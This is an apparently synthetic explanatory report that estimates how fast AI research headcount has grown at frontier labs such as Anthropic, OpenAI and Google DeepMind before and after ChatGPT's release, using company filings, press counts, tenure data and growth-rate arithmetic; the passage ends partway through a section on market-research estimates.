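# Growth of AI research headcount at frontier labs and in industry since 2018

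## What is counted and how growth is measured

AI research headcount is the number of people who work to improve artificial intelligence by devising training methods, running experiments, and building and testing models. Some of them work at frontier labs, the companies or company divisions that train general-purpose AI models at or near the best available at the time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many more work elsewhere in industry or at universities. The labs have hired heavily since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Nobody takes a census of AI researchers, so we have to use partial counts, most of them made for other purposes, to estimate whether total headcount grew faster after that release or stayed near its earlier trend.

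Research headcount matters because researchers are an input to AI progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) traces progress at the frontier to compute (computing power), algorithmic advances and data. According to Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the algorithmic advances in turn depend mainly on human thinking and the compute on which researchers run their experiments. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reports strong evidence that progress sped up on three of four measures of capability, apparently driven by the "reasoning" models that arrived in 2024. If growth in research headcount sped up as well, extra people are one candidate explanation. If it didn't, the cause more likely lies in compute, new training methods, or AI tools that now do part of the research. Economists also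 use headcounts in equations of AI progress, where a wrong growth rate for researchers gives a wrong estimate of what research yields.

### Three populations

"AI researchers" can mean the research staff of the frontier labs, the AI staff of industry as a whole, or everyone who does AI research, including professors and doctoral students. Each group is mostly contained in the next, but most counts of AI staff include some people who do no research, such as an engineer who integrates an existing model into a bank's software.

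The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, gives a rough size for the widest group, AI authors and inventors. It counts 220,520 in the United States, 50,460 in India and 48,520 in Germany in 2025, and the 21 countries it lists total about 523,000. The data firm Zeki finds these people through their output, such as papers, data repositories and new models. Its data exclude China, which publishes more AI research than any other country, but include specialists in healthcare, hardware and software engineering whom a frontier lab might not call AI researchers.

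The three populations can grow at very different rates because people move between them. When a doctoral student who already publishes on AI takes a job at Anthropic, the frontier labs and industry each gain a researcher, but the number of AI researchers in the world stays the same. Such moves into industry are common. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that 70% of new doctorates go straight into industry. A small group can double every year for several years by hiring from a pool many times its size, with little effect on the size of the pool.

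The number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada rose 22% from 2022 to 2024, or about 10% a year. Stanford HAI attributes all of that growth to graduates going into academia, so the number joining companies did not rise.

The widest population also grows when scientists switch to AI from other subjects. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) tracks these moves by labelling each computer scientist each year as AI, systems or theory, based on where most of their papers fall. It counts a change of label between one active year and the next as a migration, and people whose first label is AI as new entrants. Migrants into AI and new entrants both add to the number of AI researchers worldwide, but only new entrants add to the number of computer scientists.

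A lab's headcount can jump without new hiring when its parent company merges teams. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with the Brain team from Google Research, and Hassabis told staff in *Announcing Google DeepMind* that the two would work as "a single, focused unit". Comparing DeepMind's headcount before the merger with Google DeepMind's afterward counts the whole Brain team as growth, even though its members were already doing AI research at Google.

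### Headcount, research staff and research share

Headcount is the number of employees on a stated date, normally counting full-time staff but not contractors. Research staff are the employees whose main work is improving AI models, including research engineers but not sales, support or administrative staff. Research share is research staff divided by headcount.

Most public figures for the labs are headcounts. Epoch AI, which keeps a database of them, tries to count full-time permanent staff but warns that companies do not measure this consistently. For a company like Google, which has many businesses besides AI, it uses the headcount of the main AI division. This makes companies harder to compare, because many OpenAI employees work in support jobs, and their counterparts at Google may be outside Google DeepMind and therefore not counted. The division's headcount may also leave out people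 elsewhere in the company who work on AI. A lab that outsources a task also reports fewer employees than one that does the same task in-house.

Comparing one company with itself over time avoids some of this, but only if its mix of jobs stays the same. A lab that builds a sales force can triple its headcount while its research staff grows much less. Whitfill and Wu used headcounts from PitchBook, a commercial database that does not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, and they say their results are unbiased only if the ratio between the two groups stayed constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites growth in total staff at frontier labs of around 2–3x a year over 2023–2025, and lists the gap between employees and researchers as a weakness of the data.

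Headcounts also treat all researchers as equal. In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) deliberately measure labor as the number of people in occupations relevant to AI research, assuming that differences in skill amount to a fixed multiplier. They support this assumption by noting that wages in these occupations have kept a constant premium over the general wage level since 1970. This evidence offers some reassurance about the broad workforce, but less about a frontier lab, where a few unusual hires might matter more than the average.

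A count of people also leaves out AI systems. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI contributed nothing to research labor before 2025, an assumption they consider very defensible up to 2023 and borderline for 2024. For later years, a human headcount covers less of the total research effort.

### Stock and flow

A headcount is a stock, meaning the number of people in place on a given day, while hires are a flow, meaning they accumulate over a period. The two are easy to confuse in labor data. Job advertisements, which don't measure the number of employees, can be counted either way. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *JOLTS Frequently Asked Questions* classes openings in the US government's survey of job openings and labor turnover as a stock because the survey counts the positions open on the last business day of the month. The number of new advertisements a lab posts during a month is a flow.

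The change in headcount over a year is the flow of hires minus the flow of departures. A lab that hires 500 people and loses 200 has grown by 300, so counting only hires would overstate its growth by 200. Job advertisements are a less direct measure of growth, because some jobs go unfilled and some replace people who left. The number of people who complete AI PhDs each year is also a flow, so it can fall while the total number of people with AI doctorates keeps rising.

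### Growth factor, log points and doubling time

Suppose an invented lab had 300 employees at the end of December 2022 and 1,200 at the end of June 2025. Its headcount quadrupled in two and a half years. The annual growth factor is the number which, multiplied by itself once for each year that passed, gives that fourfold increase. With counts $N_1$ and $N_2$ taken $t$ years apart,

$$\text{growth factor} = \left(\frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)^{1/t} = 4^{1/2.5} \approx 1.74.$$

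The lab quadrupled its headcount in 2.5 years, so it grew by a factor of 1.74 a year, or 74%. Its growth rate in log points is the natural logarithm of that annual factor, ln(4)/2.5, or about 0.55. Dividing ln(2), about 0.69, by this rate gives a doubling time of 1.25 years, which is consistent with doubling twice in 2.5 years.

Logarithms are useful here because they turn the multiplication of growth factors into addition. If research staff fell from 60% of the invented lab's headcount in December 2022 to 40% in June 2025, the falling share contributes −0.16 log points a year. Adding this to the 0.55 for headcount gives research staff growth of 0.39 log points a year, or 1.48x. A direct count gives the same answer, since research staff rose from 180 (60% of 300) to 480 (40% of 1,200). Total headcount did grow 1.74x a year, but using that figure for research staff would overstate their growth.

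Published growth factors vary widely. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts annual growth in total employees at 1.4x for DeepMind, 2x for OpenAI and 2.4x for Anthropic. Those rates are shown below in the other two units, alongside the top of the range that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

| Growth factor per year | Log points per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (DeepMind) | 0.34 | 25 months |
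| 2x (OpenAI) | 0.69 | 12 months |
| 2.4x (Anthropic) | 0.88 | 9.5 months |
| 3x (top of the cited range) | 1.10 | 7.6 months |

Growth rates depend on when each count was made, and sources often don't give the date. An article from June may repeat a staff number from the previous December. If the invented lab already had its 1,200 employees in December 2024, it quadrupled in two years, growing 2x a year. If instead the earlier count was out of date, and the 300 dates from June 2022, the same growth took three years, or 1.59x a year. A six-month error in either direction can make steady growth look like a speed-up or slowdown.

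Uncertainty about dates distorts growth rates far more over short intervals. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that Anthropic had grown from 85 people at the start of the year to 300. The annual growth rate is 3.5x if that took twelve months, 5.4x if it took nine, and 12.5x if it took six. Counts several years apart reduce this error but don't show what happened in between.

### More people each year, at a steady or falling rate

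Two counts give only an average growth rate. Determining whether growth sped up takes at least three counts, which provide two intervals to compare. The invented lab could have reached 1,200 people by either of the paths below. On the slowing path, 200 of the 500 people it added in 2025 were in place by the end of June.

| End of year | Steady path: staff | Added | Growth factor | Slowing path: staff | Added | Growth factor |
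|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 300 | | | 300 | | |
| 2023 | 522 | 222 | 1.74 | 600 | 300 | 2.00 |
| 2024 | 909 | 387 | 1.74 | 1,000 | 400 | 1.67 |
| 2025 | 1,583 | 674 | 1.74 | 1,500 | 500 | 1.50 |

On both paths the lab adds more people each year than the year before, but the growth rate is constant on one path and falls on the other. For the growth rate to rise in 2024, a lab with 522 people would have had to add more than 387. If it had added 300, it would have hired more people than the year before, but its growth rate would have fallen.

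Hiring records and charts of rising staff numbers are weak evidence of acceleration by themselves. Steady exponential growth looks like a take-off on a chart with a linear scale. On a logarithmic scale it is a straight line, and a speed-up shows as an upward bend.

### The dividing date

The report compares growth from 2018 to the end of 2022 with growth from 2023 onward. ChatGPT was released a month before the split, so if the commercial boom changed how fast the field adds people, the change should appear from 2023. Other kinds of AI activity picked up around then. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* shows the number of AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub growing especially fast after 2022, to 5.58 million in 2025.

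This report splits the headcounts at the end of 2022. Someone trying to explain why Epoch AI's capability trends change slope with the reasoning models of 2024 might prefer to split them there, but choosing a date based on model performance would assume something about the effect of hiring before testing whether hiring changed. The end-2022 split does average 2023 together with 2025, which could obscure a surge that began late.

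Whitfill and Wu's data begin in 2014 for DeepMind and 2016 for OpenAI, but only in 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Rapid growth at Anthropic and DeepSeek after 2022 therefore starts from a small or recent base, with no earlier trend for comparison.

The available evidence consists of company filings, press reports and databases, records of hiring by job function, author lists of papers, surveys of PhD graduates, job postings, career profiles, and the estimates in economists' models. Some sources are more current than others. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* lists a staff database and a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, both with updates from November 2026, while Whitfill and Wu's headcounts stop in 2024.

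## Staff counts in company filings: Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Chinese labs

Company filings are the most reliable of these sources because misstating a number in one can have legal consequences. A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it sells shares to the public in the United States, and under the Securities Act of 1933 investors can sue the company and its directors over a materially false statement in it. British companies file yearly accounts with Companies House, a public registry, and directors who knowingly approve accounts that break the rules commit an offence. Staff numbers in the press, by contrast, are often rounded, undated and from an unnamed source.

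Nobody in government verifies the staff counts in company filings. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy, and a warning that the information may change. Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) a week later. Auditors examine the financial statements, but a US company normally gives its headcount in the description of its business, which they don't audit. In Britain, the number of employees belongs in the notes to the accounts, which the auditor does cover.

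American filings normally give the number of staff on a particular day, while British law requires the average over the year, which is lower than the year-end number at a growing company. If a company doubles its staff over a year at a constant percentage rate, the average is 1/(2 ln 2), or about 72%, of the December 31 count. Comparing a British average for 2022 with an American year-end count for 2024 therefore overstates growth. Comparing two averages or two year-end counts avoids the problem.

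British accounts are also slow to appear. DeepMind's *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2023), which covers 2022, has a Companies House stamp dated September 29, 2023, nine months after the year ended. By comparison, Anthropic published its staff count for September 30, 2026 within five weeks of that date.

The bigger drawback of filings is that they cover little of the field. A private American company publishes no accounts until it prepares to sell shares to the public. The legal entity that files may be much smaller or larger than the group that builds the models. Few companies break down their staff by function.

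### Anthropic's headcount since 2023

Anthropic has the best series of any frontier lab, although only its later half comes from a filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) takes two counts from the registration statement: roughly 940 people at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 on September 30, 2026. That is a 5.6-fold increase in 21 months, or

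$$\left(\frac{5300}{940}\right)^{1/1.75} \approx 2.7$$

a year, which means doubling about every eight and a half months. It is somewhat faster than the 2.4x that *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* gives for the company.

For 2023 we have to rely on press reports. Pasricha reported in The Information that Anthropic had 85 people at the start of the year and 300 late in the year. Fortune (2025) gives around 500 for late 2023. Neither late-2023 figure has an exact date, and the growth factors below differ a good deal depending on which one is used. Both columns treat the late-2023 figure as the count for December 31.

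| Period | If Anthropic had 300 staff at the end of 2023 | If it had 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 3.5x | 5.9x |
| 2024 | 3.1x | 1.9x |
| January 2025 to September 2026 (annual rate) | 2.7x | 2.7x |

If Anthropic had 300 people at the end of 2023, its growth slowed a little in each period. If it had 500, growth fell sharply in 2024 and then recovered. The growth rate rose after 2024 if the end-2023 headcount was above 350, and fell if it was below. Even with the lower number, the timing of the slowdown is uncertain. If the 300 dates from the end of October, growth over the next 14 months was 2.7x a year, the same as the later rate, and the whole slowdown happened in 2023.

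Anthropic's growth rate fell after 2024, whichever of the disputed late-2023 counts is right. Its staff grew from 85 at the start of 2023 to 940 at the end of 2024, an average of 3.3x a year, compared with 2.7x afterward. The 85 is a press figure, but the true number would have to be about 130 for the slowdown to disappear.

Anthropic's headcount grew by about 855 in the two years to the end of 2024 and by about 4,360 in the next 21 months.

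The filing's two counts don't show whether growth changed within those 21 months. Fortune put the staff at about 2,300 in early December 2025, close to the roughly 2,350 that steady growth between the two counts would have produced by then.

The other number has to be worked out from revenue. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's revenue per employee was $1.4 million for the twelve months ending in September 2025. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) gives revenue of $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,200%, which implies about $2.56 billion for the same months of 2025. That total leaves out the last quarter of 2024, when revenue was presumably below the quarterly average of $0.58 billion for the first half of 2025. Revenue for the full twelve months would then be between $2.56 billion and $3.14 billion. Dividing by $1.4 million gives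 a staff of between 1,800 and 2,250 in September 2025, before allowing for rounding, or about 1,970 if revenue grew steadily.

This assumes that Anthropic divides by its staff at the end of the period. The 2026 ratio suggests it does, since $6.6 million times 5,300 is about $35 billion, roughly the nine-month revenue plus one quarter of 2025. The range is too wide to rule out a modest change of pace, but a sudden surge in 2026 looks unlikely.

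An outside estimate from Revelio Labs is less useful. *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives 617 people in 2023 and 4,747 in June 2026. The later number is about 15% above what steady growth between the filing's counts would give, while the earlier one is double The Information's 300. Revelio Labs' numbers imply growth of 1.8x to 2.3x a year, depending on which month of 2023 the 617 refers to. That is well below the filing's rate, and most of the gap could come from the 2023 estimate being too high.

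These figures don't allow a comparison with the years before 2023. Anthropic started in 2021, and if it had only its seven cofounders then, it had to grow about 3.5x a year to reach 85 people two years later. Successful startups typically grow that fast early on, so this rate is not a useful baseline for measuring how the AI boom affected hiring. A fall from 3.5x to 2.7x might only reflect the company getting bigger.

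The 5,300 also includes sales, support and administrative staff. Commercial work has clearly grown. According to Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, nearly 2,000 customers now pay Anthropic $1 million or more a year, which takes sales and support staff. If the research share of headcount had fallen by a third between the end of 2024 and September 2026, research staff would have grown 2.1x a year instead of 2.7x. If it had halved, they would have grown 1.8x a year. Either rate is still fast, but growth in research staff would have slowed more since 2023 and 2024 than growth in total headcount, unless the research share was already falling just as quickly in those years.

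### Personnel expense as a substitute for headcount

Anthropic publishes both its headcount and its spending on staff, and its figures suggest that spending is a poor guide to headcount growth at companies that don't publish their headcount. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's personnel expenses rose 486% in a year, to $3.152 billion for the first half of 2026, which is 5.9 times the earlier figure. Headcount probably grew about 2.7x over the same year, if it rose steadily between the two counts in the filing. Estimating headcount growth from spending would therefore have overstated it by a factor of more than two.

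The 486% rise implies that the expense was about $540 million in the first half of 2025, so the increase was about $2.6 billion. Stock-based compensation, meaning pay in company shares, made up $1.9 billion of the increase, and cash pay made up $510 million. Anthropic linked both increases to growth in headcount, which must be part of the explanation, but expense per employee also roughly doubled.

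A company's personnel expense can rise steeply without any hiring if its share price climbs and it keeps granting shares to existing employees. Under US accounting rules, a company generally values a share award at the price on the day it grants the award, then spreads that cost over the period in which the employee earns the shares. The same number of shares therefore costs more to grant after the price rises. Anthropic's valuation rose about eightfold, from the $183 billion Fortune reported in December 2025 to $1.5 trillion at its public offering in November 2026.

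Personnel expense also leaves out most of what employees gain. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, estimates that at the offering price of $83 a share, Anthropic's staff held $232 billion in combined wealth, or about $44 million each. Personnel expense for the first nine months of 2026 was $4.8 billion, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 人力成本曝光*, a Chinese news report on the amended filing. The accounts record a share award at its value when granted, so a later rise in the share price mostly adds to employees' wealth without adding to the expense. Two labs with equal staffs could report very different costs only because one granted its shares before a jump in price and the other after.

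Cash pay tracks headcount more closely. It was at most $540 million in the first half of 2025, the approximate total personnel expense for that period, so an increase of $510 million means it grew at least 1.9x. To have grown 2.7x, in line with headcount, it would have had to start at about $300 million, a little over half of the total, which seems plausible. Anyone inferring headcount from accounts should therefore remove stock pay first, if the company reports it separately. Stock pay made up $1.1 billion of Anthropic's $1.7 billion expense for the third quarter of 2026, or almost two thirds.

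Kabir's figure of $106,920 per employee a month is the quarter's $1.7 billion divided by three months and by 5,300 people, the headcount on the quarter's last day. Using the closing headcount understates the cost per employee because Anthropic was growing quickly. If it grew steadily, it averaged about 4,700 people during the quarter, which makes the monthly cost closer to $120,000.

A few hires can distort spending figures too. Kabir mentions a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year. That researcher counts as one person in a headcount, but $1 billion would pay for about 780 employees for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee in the third quarter.

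Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. The subsidiary is a small part of OpenAI, so its headcount is a poor guide to the size of the whole company. Staff costs can also differ widely between entities, so one lab's cost per head is not a safe estimate for another's.

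### Google DeepMind's British accounts

The accounts of DeepMind's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, do not give a usable number of employees. According to the forecasting firm FutureSearch, the accounts for 2019 through 2024 give no average headcount, because other companies in the Alphabet group employ the staff and charge DeepMind Technologies for their work. The 2023 accounts are consistent with this explanation, since they list DeepMind's reliance on other group companies for talent as a business risk. DeepMind should otherwise be the best case for comparing growth before and after 2022, because it is older than OpenAI and Anthropic and its British company has filed accounts throughout the period.

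The remaining evidence for DeepMind is its staff costs and a few rounded headcounts from the press. The Standard's *Artificial intelligence lab DeepMind loses US649m* gives staff and related costs of £398 million in 2018 and £468 million in 2019, and a worldwide staff of around 1,000. ITPro's *Alphabet helps DeepMind to turn its first ever profit*, which covers the 2020 results, reports "over 1,000" employees and staff costs of £473 million. ITPro dates that cost to 2019, which conflicts with The Standard's figure. It may be the 2020 figure, in which case costs barely rose that year. The headcounts don't resolve this, because a change from "around 1,000" to "over 1,000" could mean no growth or quite a lot.

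FutureSearch puts DeepMind's staff-cost recharges for 2024 at £1.01 billion. Compared with £468 million in 2019, that is growth of 1.17x a year, close to the 1.18x between 2018 and 2019. These figures do not reliably show steady growth of about 17% a year with no acceleration after 2022, because "staff and related costs" and "staff-cost recharges" may not cover the same things, and a recharge is a payment between two parts of Alphabet. DeepMind's income is also internal, since it sells only to Google companies, according to ITPro. Alphabet can change how it divides work and costs among its subsidiaries, and so change these figures, without hiring or losing anybody.

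The £1.01 billion gives only a wide range for headcount. It would pay for roughly 2,200 employees at DeepMind's own 2019 cost of about £0.47 million a person, or about 430 at the £2.3 million a person that OpenAI's British arm spent in 2025. The true cost per head is presumably between these two figures, but the accounts don't give it.

DeepMind's April 2023 merger with Google Brain adds a break in the headcount series four months into the later of the two periods we want to compare. Brain was not a company and filed no accounts, so we have no legal record of its size with which to build a combined series back to 2018.

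Suppose, as an invented example, that DeepMind had 1,500 people and Brain had 1,000 when they merged. The division's headcount would jump from 1,500 to 2,500, or 1.67x, without any hiring. Spread over three years, the jump adds 0.17 log points a year to measured growth. If the combined teams really grew 1.2x a year, comparing DeepMind before the merger with Google DeepMind after it would show growth of about 1.4x a year, an apparent acceleration caused entirely by the merger.

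The British company's accounts don't have to show such a jump, since Brain's staff could stay on the payrolls of other Google companies. But since April 2023 the British company has been one part of a larger division, so its costs can move differently from the division's headcount. According to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Google is concentrating its AI leadership in Mountain View, California, and some London staff are leaving, though Google says London remains an important hub. British staff costs could therefore fall in 2026 even if Google DeepMind as a whole grows.

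The best way to assess DeepMind's growth would be to compare 2018 to 2022 with mid-2023 onward, leaving out the months around the merger, but the public accounts don't give headcounts for either period. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* puts growth in DeepMind's total staff at 1.4x a year, much faster than the 1.17x for staff costs. If both figures are about right, staff costs understated headcount growth at DeepMind but overstated it at Anthropic, so no single correction would make them a good measure of headcount growth.

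### Zhipu and MiniMax

Two Chinese developers of general-purpose models, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Their prospectuses count research and development staff separately. Zhipu reported 883 employees on June 30, 2025, of whom 657 worked in research and development. MiniMax reported 385 on September 30, 2025, with about 284 in research and development. Research and development staff made up 74% of employees at both companies.

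A research and development department can include engineers who build products as well as people who improve models, so 74% is probably an upper limit on the research share as defined here. Together, these companies had about 1,270 employees, while Anthropic had about 1,970 in September 2025 if it grew steadily. But their 940 research and development staff would have equaled Anthropic's research staff if a little under half of Anthropic's employees did research. Comparing total headcounts may therefore overstate Anthropic's lead in researchers.

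Each prospectus gives a headcount for a single date, so neither shows a growth rate. MiniMax was founded around the beginning of 2022 and has almost no earlier record to compare with. Zhipu was founded in 2019, so a count from before ChatGPT would be useful. Hong Kong's listing rules require companies to state their number of employees in each annual report, so these reports will show both labs' headcounts from 2025 onward, but not their growth before 2023.

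## Staff counts from press reports and databases: OpenAI, Meta and xAI

OpenAI is the best lab for comparing growth before and after ChatGPT's release at the end of 2022, because dated counts of its staff go back to 2016, far enough to calculate a growth rate for each period. Most of the later counts come from journalists and are less reliable than a filing. According to the research firm Sacra, OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering on June 8, 2026 and is aiming for a listing by 2027, so it has not yet had to publish a headcount the way Anthropic did. There are far fewer counts for Meta and xAI, and both have reorganized so often that few of those counts describe the same group of people.

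### How Epoch AI's database works

Epoch AI's database of AI companies is the main public collection of these counts. Epoch AI launched it in September 2025 with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025) describes a first version with seven companies and 40 staff counts. A later version has 11 companies and 51 staff counts.

Epoch AI uses only public reports and leaves out commercial databases, so anyone can check where a number came from. It accepts statements by companies, their executives and their staff, as well as figures that an established news outlet obtained itself, usually from an insider or a leaked document. An article that only repeats someone else's number doesn't count as a media report.

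Each record includes the date when the company had that many people and the date when the source published the number. It also has a type, which depends on whether the count covers the permanent staff of a whole company or main AI division (such as Google DeepMind), a single team or role, or contractors.

Epoch AI also rates its confidence in each record. "Confident" means an official or primary source with a specific figure, "Likely" means a credible secondary source such as a news report that relies on insiders, and "Uncertain" means a weaker source or a doubtful claim. The ratings don't cover whether two records are comparable. OpenAI's count of 52 for 2016, for example, has the top rating because it comes from a tax return, but the tax return counts people differently from a news report, as explained below.

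Epoch AI warns that no single data point is completely reliable, since companies sometimes make false claims and journalists catch only some of them. Companies also differ in how they outsource work and define their AI divisions, which makes their staff counts harder to compare. The later version of the database leaves four of its 51 staff counts off the main chart, which Epoch AI usually does when a count isn't comparable with the others.

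Epoch AI notes in its work on revenue per employee that a staff count may also be months old when it is published. If a lab's staff doubles every year, a six-month-old count is about 29% too low.

For the same work on revenue per employee, Epoch AI had no reported current headcounts for OpenAI and Anthropic, so it assumed that each company had kept growing at its average rate from the previous six months. That is reasonable for estimating revenue per employee, but using the resulting headcounts to measure growth would be circular.

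### OpenAI from 2016 to 2022

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, so its yearly tax returns (Form 990) are public. The 2016 return lists 52 employees, and the 2018 return, copied in Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*, lists 113. The two figures use the same definition and imply growth of about 1.47x a year.

The figure on the tax form includes everyone employed during the calendar year, even those who left before December, so it overstates the number employed at any one time. OpenAI's *Team update*, apparently from early 2017, puts the team at 45 people, about 13% below the 2016 tax figure. Reducing the 2018 tax figure by the same 13% gives 98, which is consistent with the around 100 people OpenAI said it employed when it launched its profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019.

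The nonprofit's tax returns are useless for counting OpenAI's staff after 2018, because OpenAI moved its staff into the new company. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the returns, shows $12.2 million of ordinary salaries and wages in 2018, $364,000 in 2020, and nothing in 2023 or 2024. The 2020 return lists 11 employees, and the 2024 return lists one.

*Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, an online post apparently from August 2022, estimates that OpenAI had 145 researchers, around half of the organization. That implies a total of about 290 people. "Around half" could easily mean 45% or 55%, so the total might have been anywhere from about 260 to 320.

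The Information reported 375 employees in February 2023, a direct count only six weeks after the end of 2022. Steady growth between the August estimate and this count would put headcount at about 350 at the end of December. Using 350 as the dividing point instead would change the growth rates below very little.

### OpenAI since ChatGPT

OpenAI's staff doubled between February and November 2023, to about 770. That November, the board briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive, and nearly all employees signed a letter threatening to leave. The November total is one of the most reliable in the series because journalists were comparing it with the number of signatures on the letter.

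Sherwood News put OpenAI's headcount at 1,700 in an article on the company's leadership changes, apparently from autumn 2024. A year later, The Information's organization chart *OpenAI*, updated November 26, gave "more than 3,000" (Palazzolo and Muppidi, 2025). In March 2026 the Financial Times reported about 4,500, citing two people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to Fortune (2026). The March 26 version of The Information's chart also gave roughly 4,500 (Palazzolo, Muppidi and Gardizy, 2026).

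The latest press count, in the July 16 version of *OpenAI* (Palazzolo, 2026), is still roughly 4,500. The Information probably updated the list of executives but not the headcount, though OpenAI may instead have stopped growing for almost four months. The calculations below therefore use the March date.

| Date | OpenAI staff | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 2016, full year | 52 | Tax return |
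| Early 2017 (apparently) | 45 | OpenAI |
| 2018, full year | 113 | Tax return |
| March 2019 | about 100 | OpenAI |
| August 2022 (apparently) | about 290 | Inferred from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* |
| February 2023 | 375 | The Information |
| November 2023 | about 770 | The Information |
| Autumn 2024 (apparently) | 1,700 | Sherwood News |
| November 2025 | more than 3,000 | Palazzolo and Muppidi |
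| March 2026 | about 4,500 | Fortune, citing the Financial Times |

OpenAI's staff counts of "more than 3,000" in late November 2025 and 4,500 in March 2026 don't require a hiring surge that winter. Treating the first count as exactly 3,000 gives growth of 3.6x a year, but "more than 3,000" is only a lower limit. If OpenAI grew steadily from 1,700 people in autumn 2024 to 4,500 in March 2026, it had about 3,700 in late November 2025, which is consistent with the reported count.

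### Growth before and after the end of 2022

For the earlier period, the best pair of counts is the 100 people of March 2019 and the 375 of February 2023. Both are numbers of people in place at one time, and they are 3.9 years apart:

$$\left(\frac{375}{100}\right)^{1/3.93} \approx 1.40.$$

If we start instead from the 113 on the 2018 tax return and treat it as a year-end figure, annual growth is 1.34x. Starting from the 52 in 2016 gives 1.35x if that figure describes the middle of the year. So OpenAI's headcount grew by a third or a little more each year before 2023, whichever starting point we choose.

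For the later period, the 375 of February 2023 and the 4,500 of March 2026 are about 3.1 years apart:

$$\left(\frac{4500}{375}\right)^{1/3.09} \approx 2.2.$$

OpenAI's headcount growth rate rose from 0.34 to 0.80 log points a year, cutting the doubling time from about two years to ten months. At the earlier rate, the company would have had about 1,060 people by March 2026, less than a quarter of the number reported.

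Only a very large error in the 2026 count could account for this acceleration. The founding of Anthropic does not explain the slower early growth either. Several OpenAI employees left to start Anthropic, including Dario Amodei, whom the 2018 tax return lists as research director. But if 20 more people had still been at OpenAI in February 2023, its earlier growth factor would have been only 1.42 instead of 1.40.

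Whether growth changed again after 2023 is harder to tell.

| Interval | Growth factor per year | Log points per year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 to February 2023 | 1.4 | 0.34 |
| February to November 2023 | 2.6 | 0.95 |
| November 2023 to autumn 2024 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| Autumn 2024 to March 2026 | 1.9 | 0.66 |

These figures suggest a sudden acceleration in 2023 and a partial slowdown from late 2024. The table places the 1,700 employees at the end of September 2024. If OpenAI reached that number only at the end of December, growth was 2.0x a year before then and 2.2x afterward, so it did not slow after 2024. Without the 1,700 figure, growth was 2.6x in 2023 and averaged 2.1x a year from November 2023 to March 2026. Growth probably slowed somewhat after the first year, but the timing is unknown.

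These rates describe total staff. OpenAI's research staff has probably grown more slowly than its total headcount, because the company had few sales and support people in 2019, when it said it was organized around AI capabilities, safety and policy.

### Two checks on the recent rate

The average time employees have been at a company gives a second estimate of its growth rate, because a company that is growing fast is full of recent hires. Suppose headcount grows steadily at $g$ log points a year and employees leave at a constant yearly rate $d$, whatever their length of service. Then

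$$\text{average tenure in years} = \frac{1}{g+d}.$$

Business Chief's *Inside OpenAI's Plans to Keep Pace with Competitors* gives an average tenure of about 16 months for OpenAI's employees in the United States. That makes $g+d$ equal to 0.75. If nobody left, growth would be 2.1x a year, and if a tenth of the staff left each year, it would be 1.9x. Had OpenAI kept growing at its earlier rate of 1.4x, with a tenth of the staff leaving each year, average tenure would be about 27 months. The formula is rough, since OpenAI's growth wasn't steady and newer employees may be more likely to leave than longer-serving ones. But this check uses no headcounts and gives nearly the same growth rate as the press counts.

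The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that OpenAI wanted to reach about 8,000 people by the end of the year, with most of the new staff in product development, engineering, research and sales. Going from 4,500 to 8,000 in nine months would mean adding about 12 people a day. That would be a large acceleration in the number of people added, but the growth rate, 2.1x a year, would be almost exactly OpenAI's average since February 2023.

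The 12 a day is also a net figure, so OpenAI would have to replace everyone who left on top of that. If it still had only 4,500 people in mid-July, it would have needed to add about 21 a day from then on to meet the target.

OpenAI's plan to add 3,500 people is weaker evidence than a staff count. An undated Futurism article describes a "significant hiring slowdown" under Altman, which is hard to reconcile with that plan, though the two reports may describe different months. The public counts don't show whether OpenAI is on course for 8,000 staff, because the only press figure since March appears to repeat an earlier one.

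### Why market-research firms give other numbers

Companies such as PitchBook, RocketReach and LeadIQ sell headcount estimates for thousands of businesses. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, the 2025 compilation whose growth rates appear earlier in this report, relies mostly on such companies and puts OpenAI at about 7,400 employees around the end of September 2025. Interpolating between press counts, assuming steady growth, gives about 3,300 for the same date. The companies' estimates agreed quite well with the press counts until the end of 2023, but the gap then widened until the estimates were more than twice as high.

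Estimates for 2026 are even more scattered.

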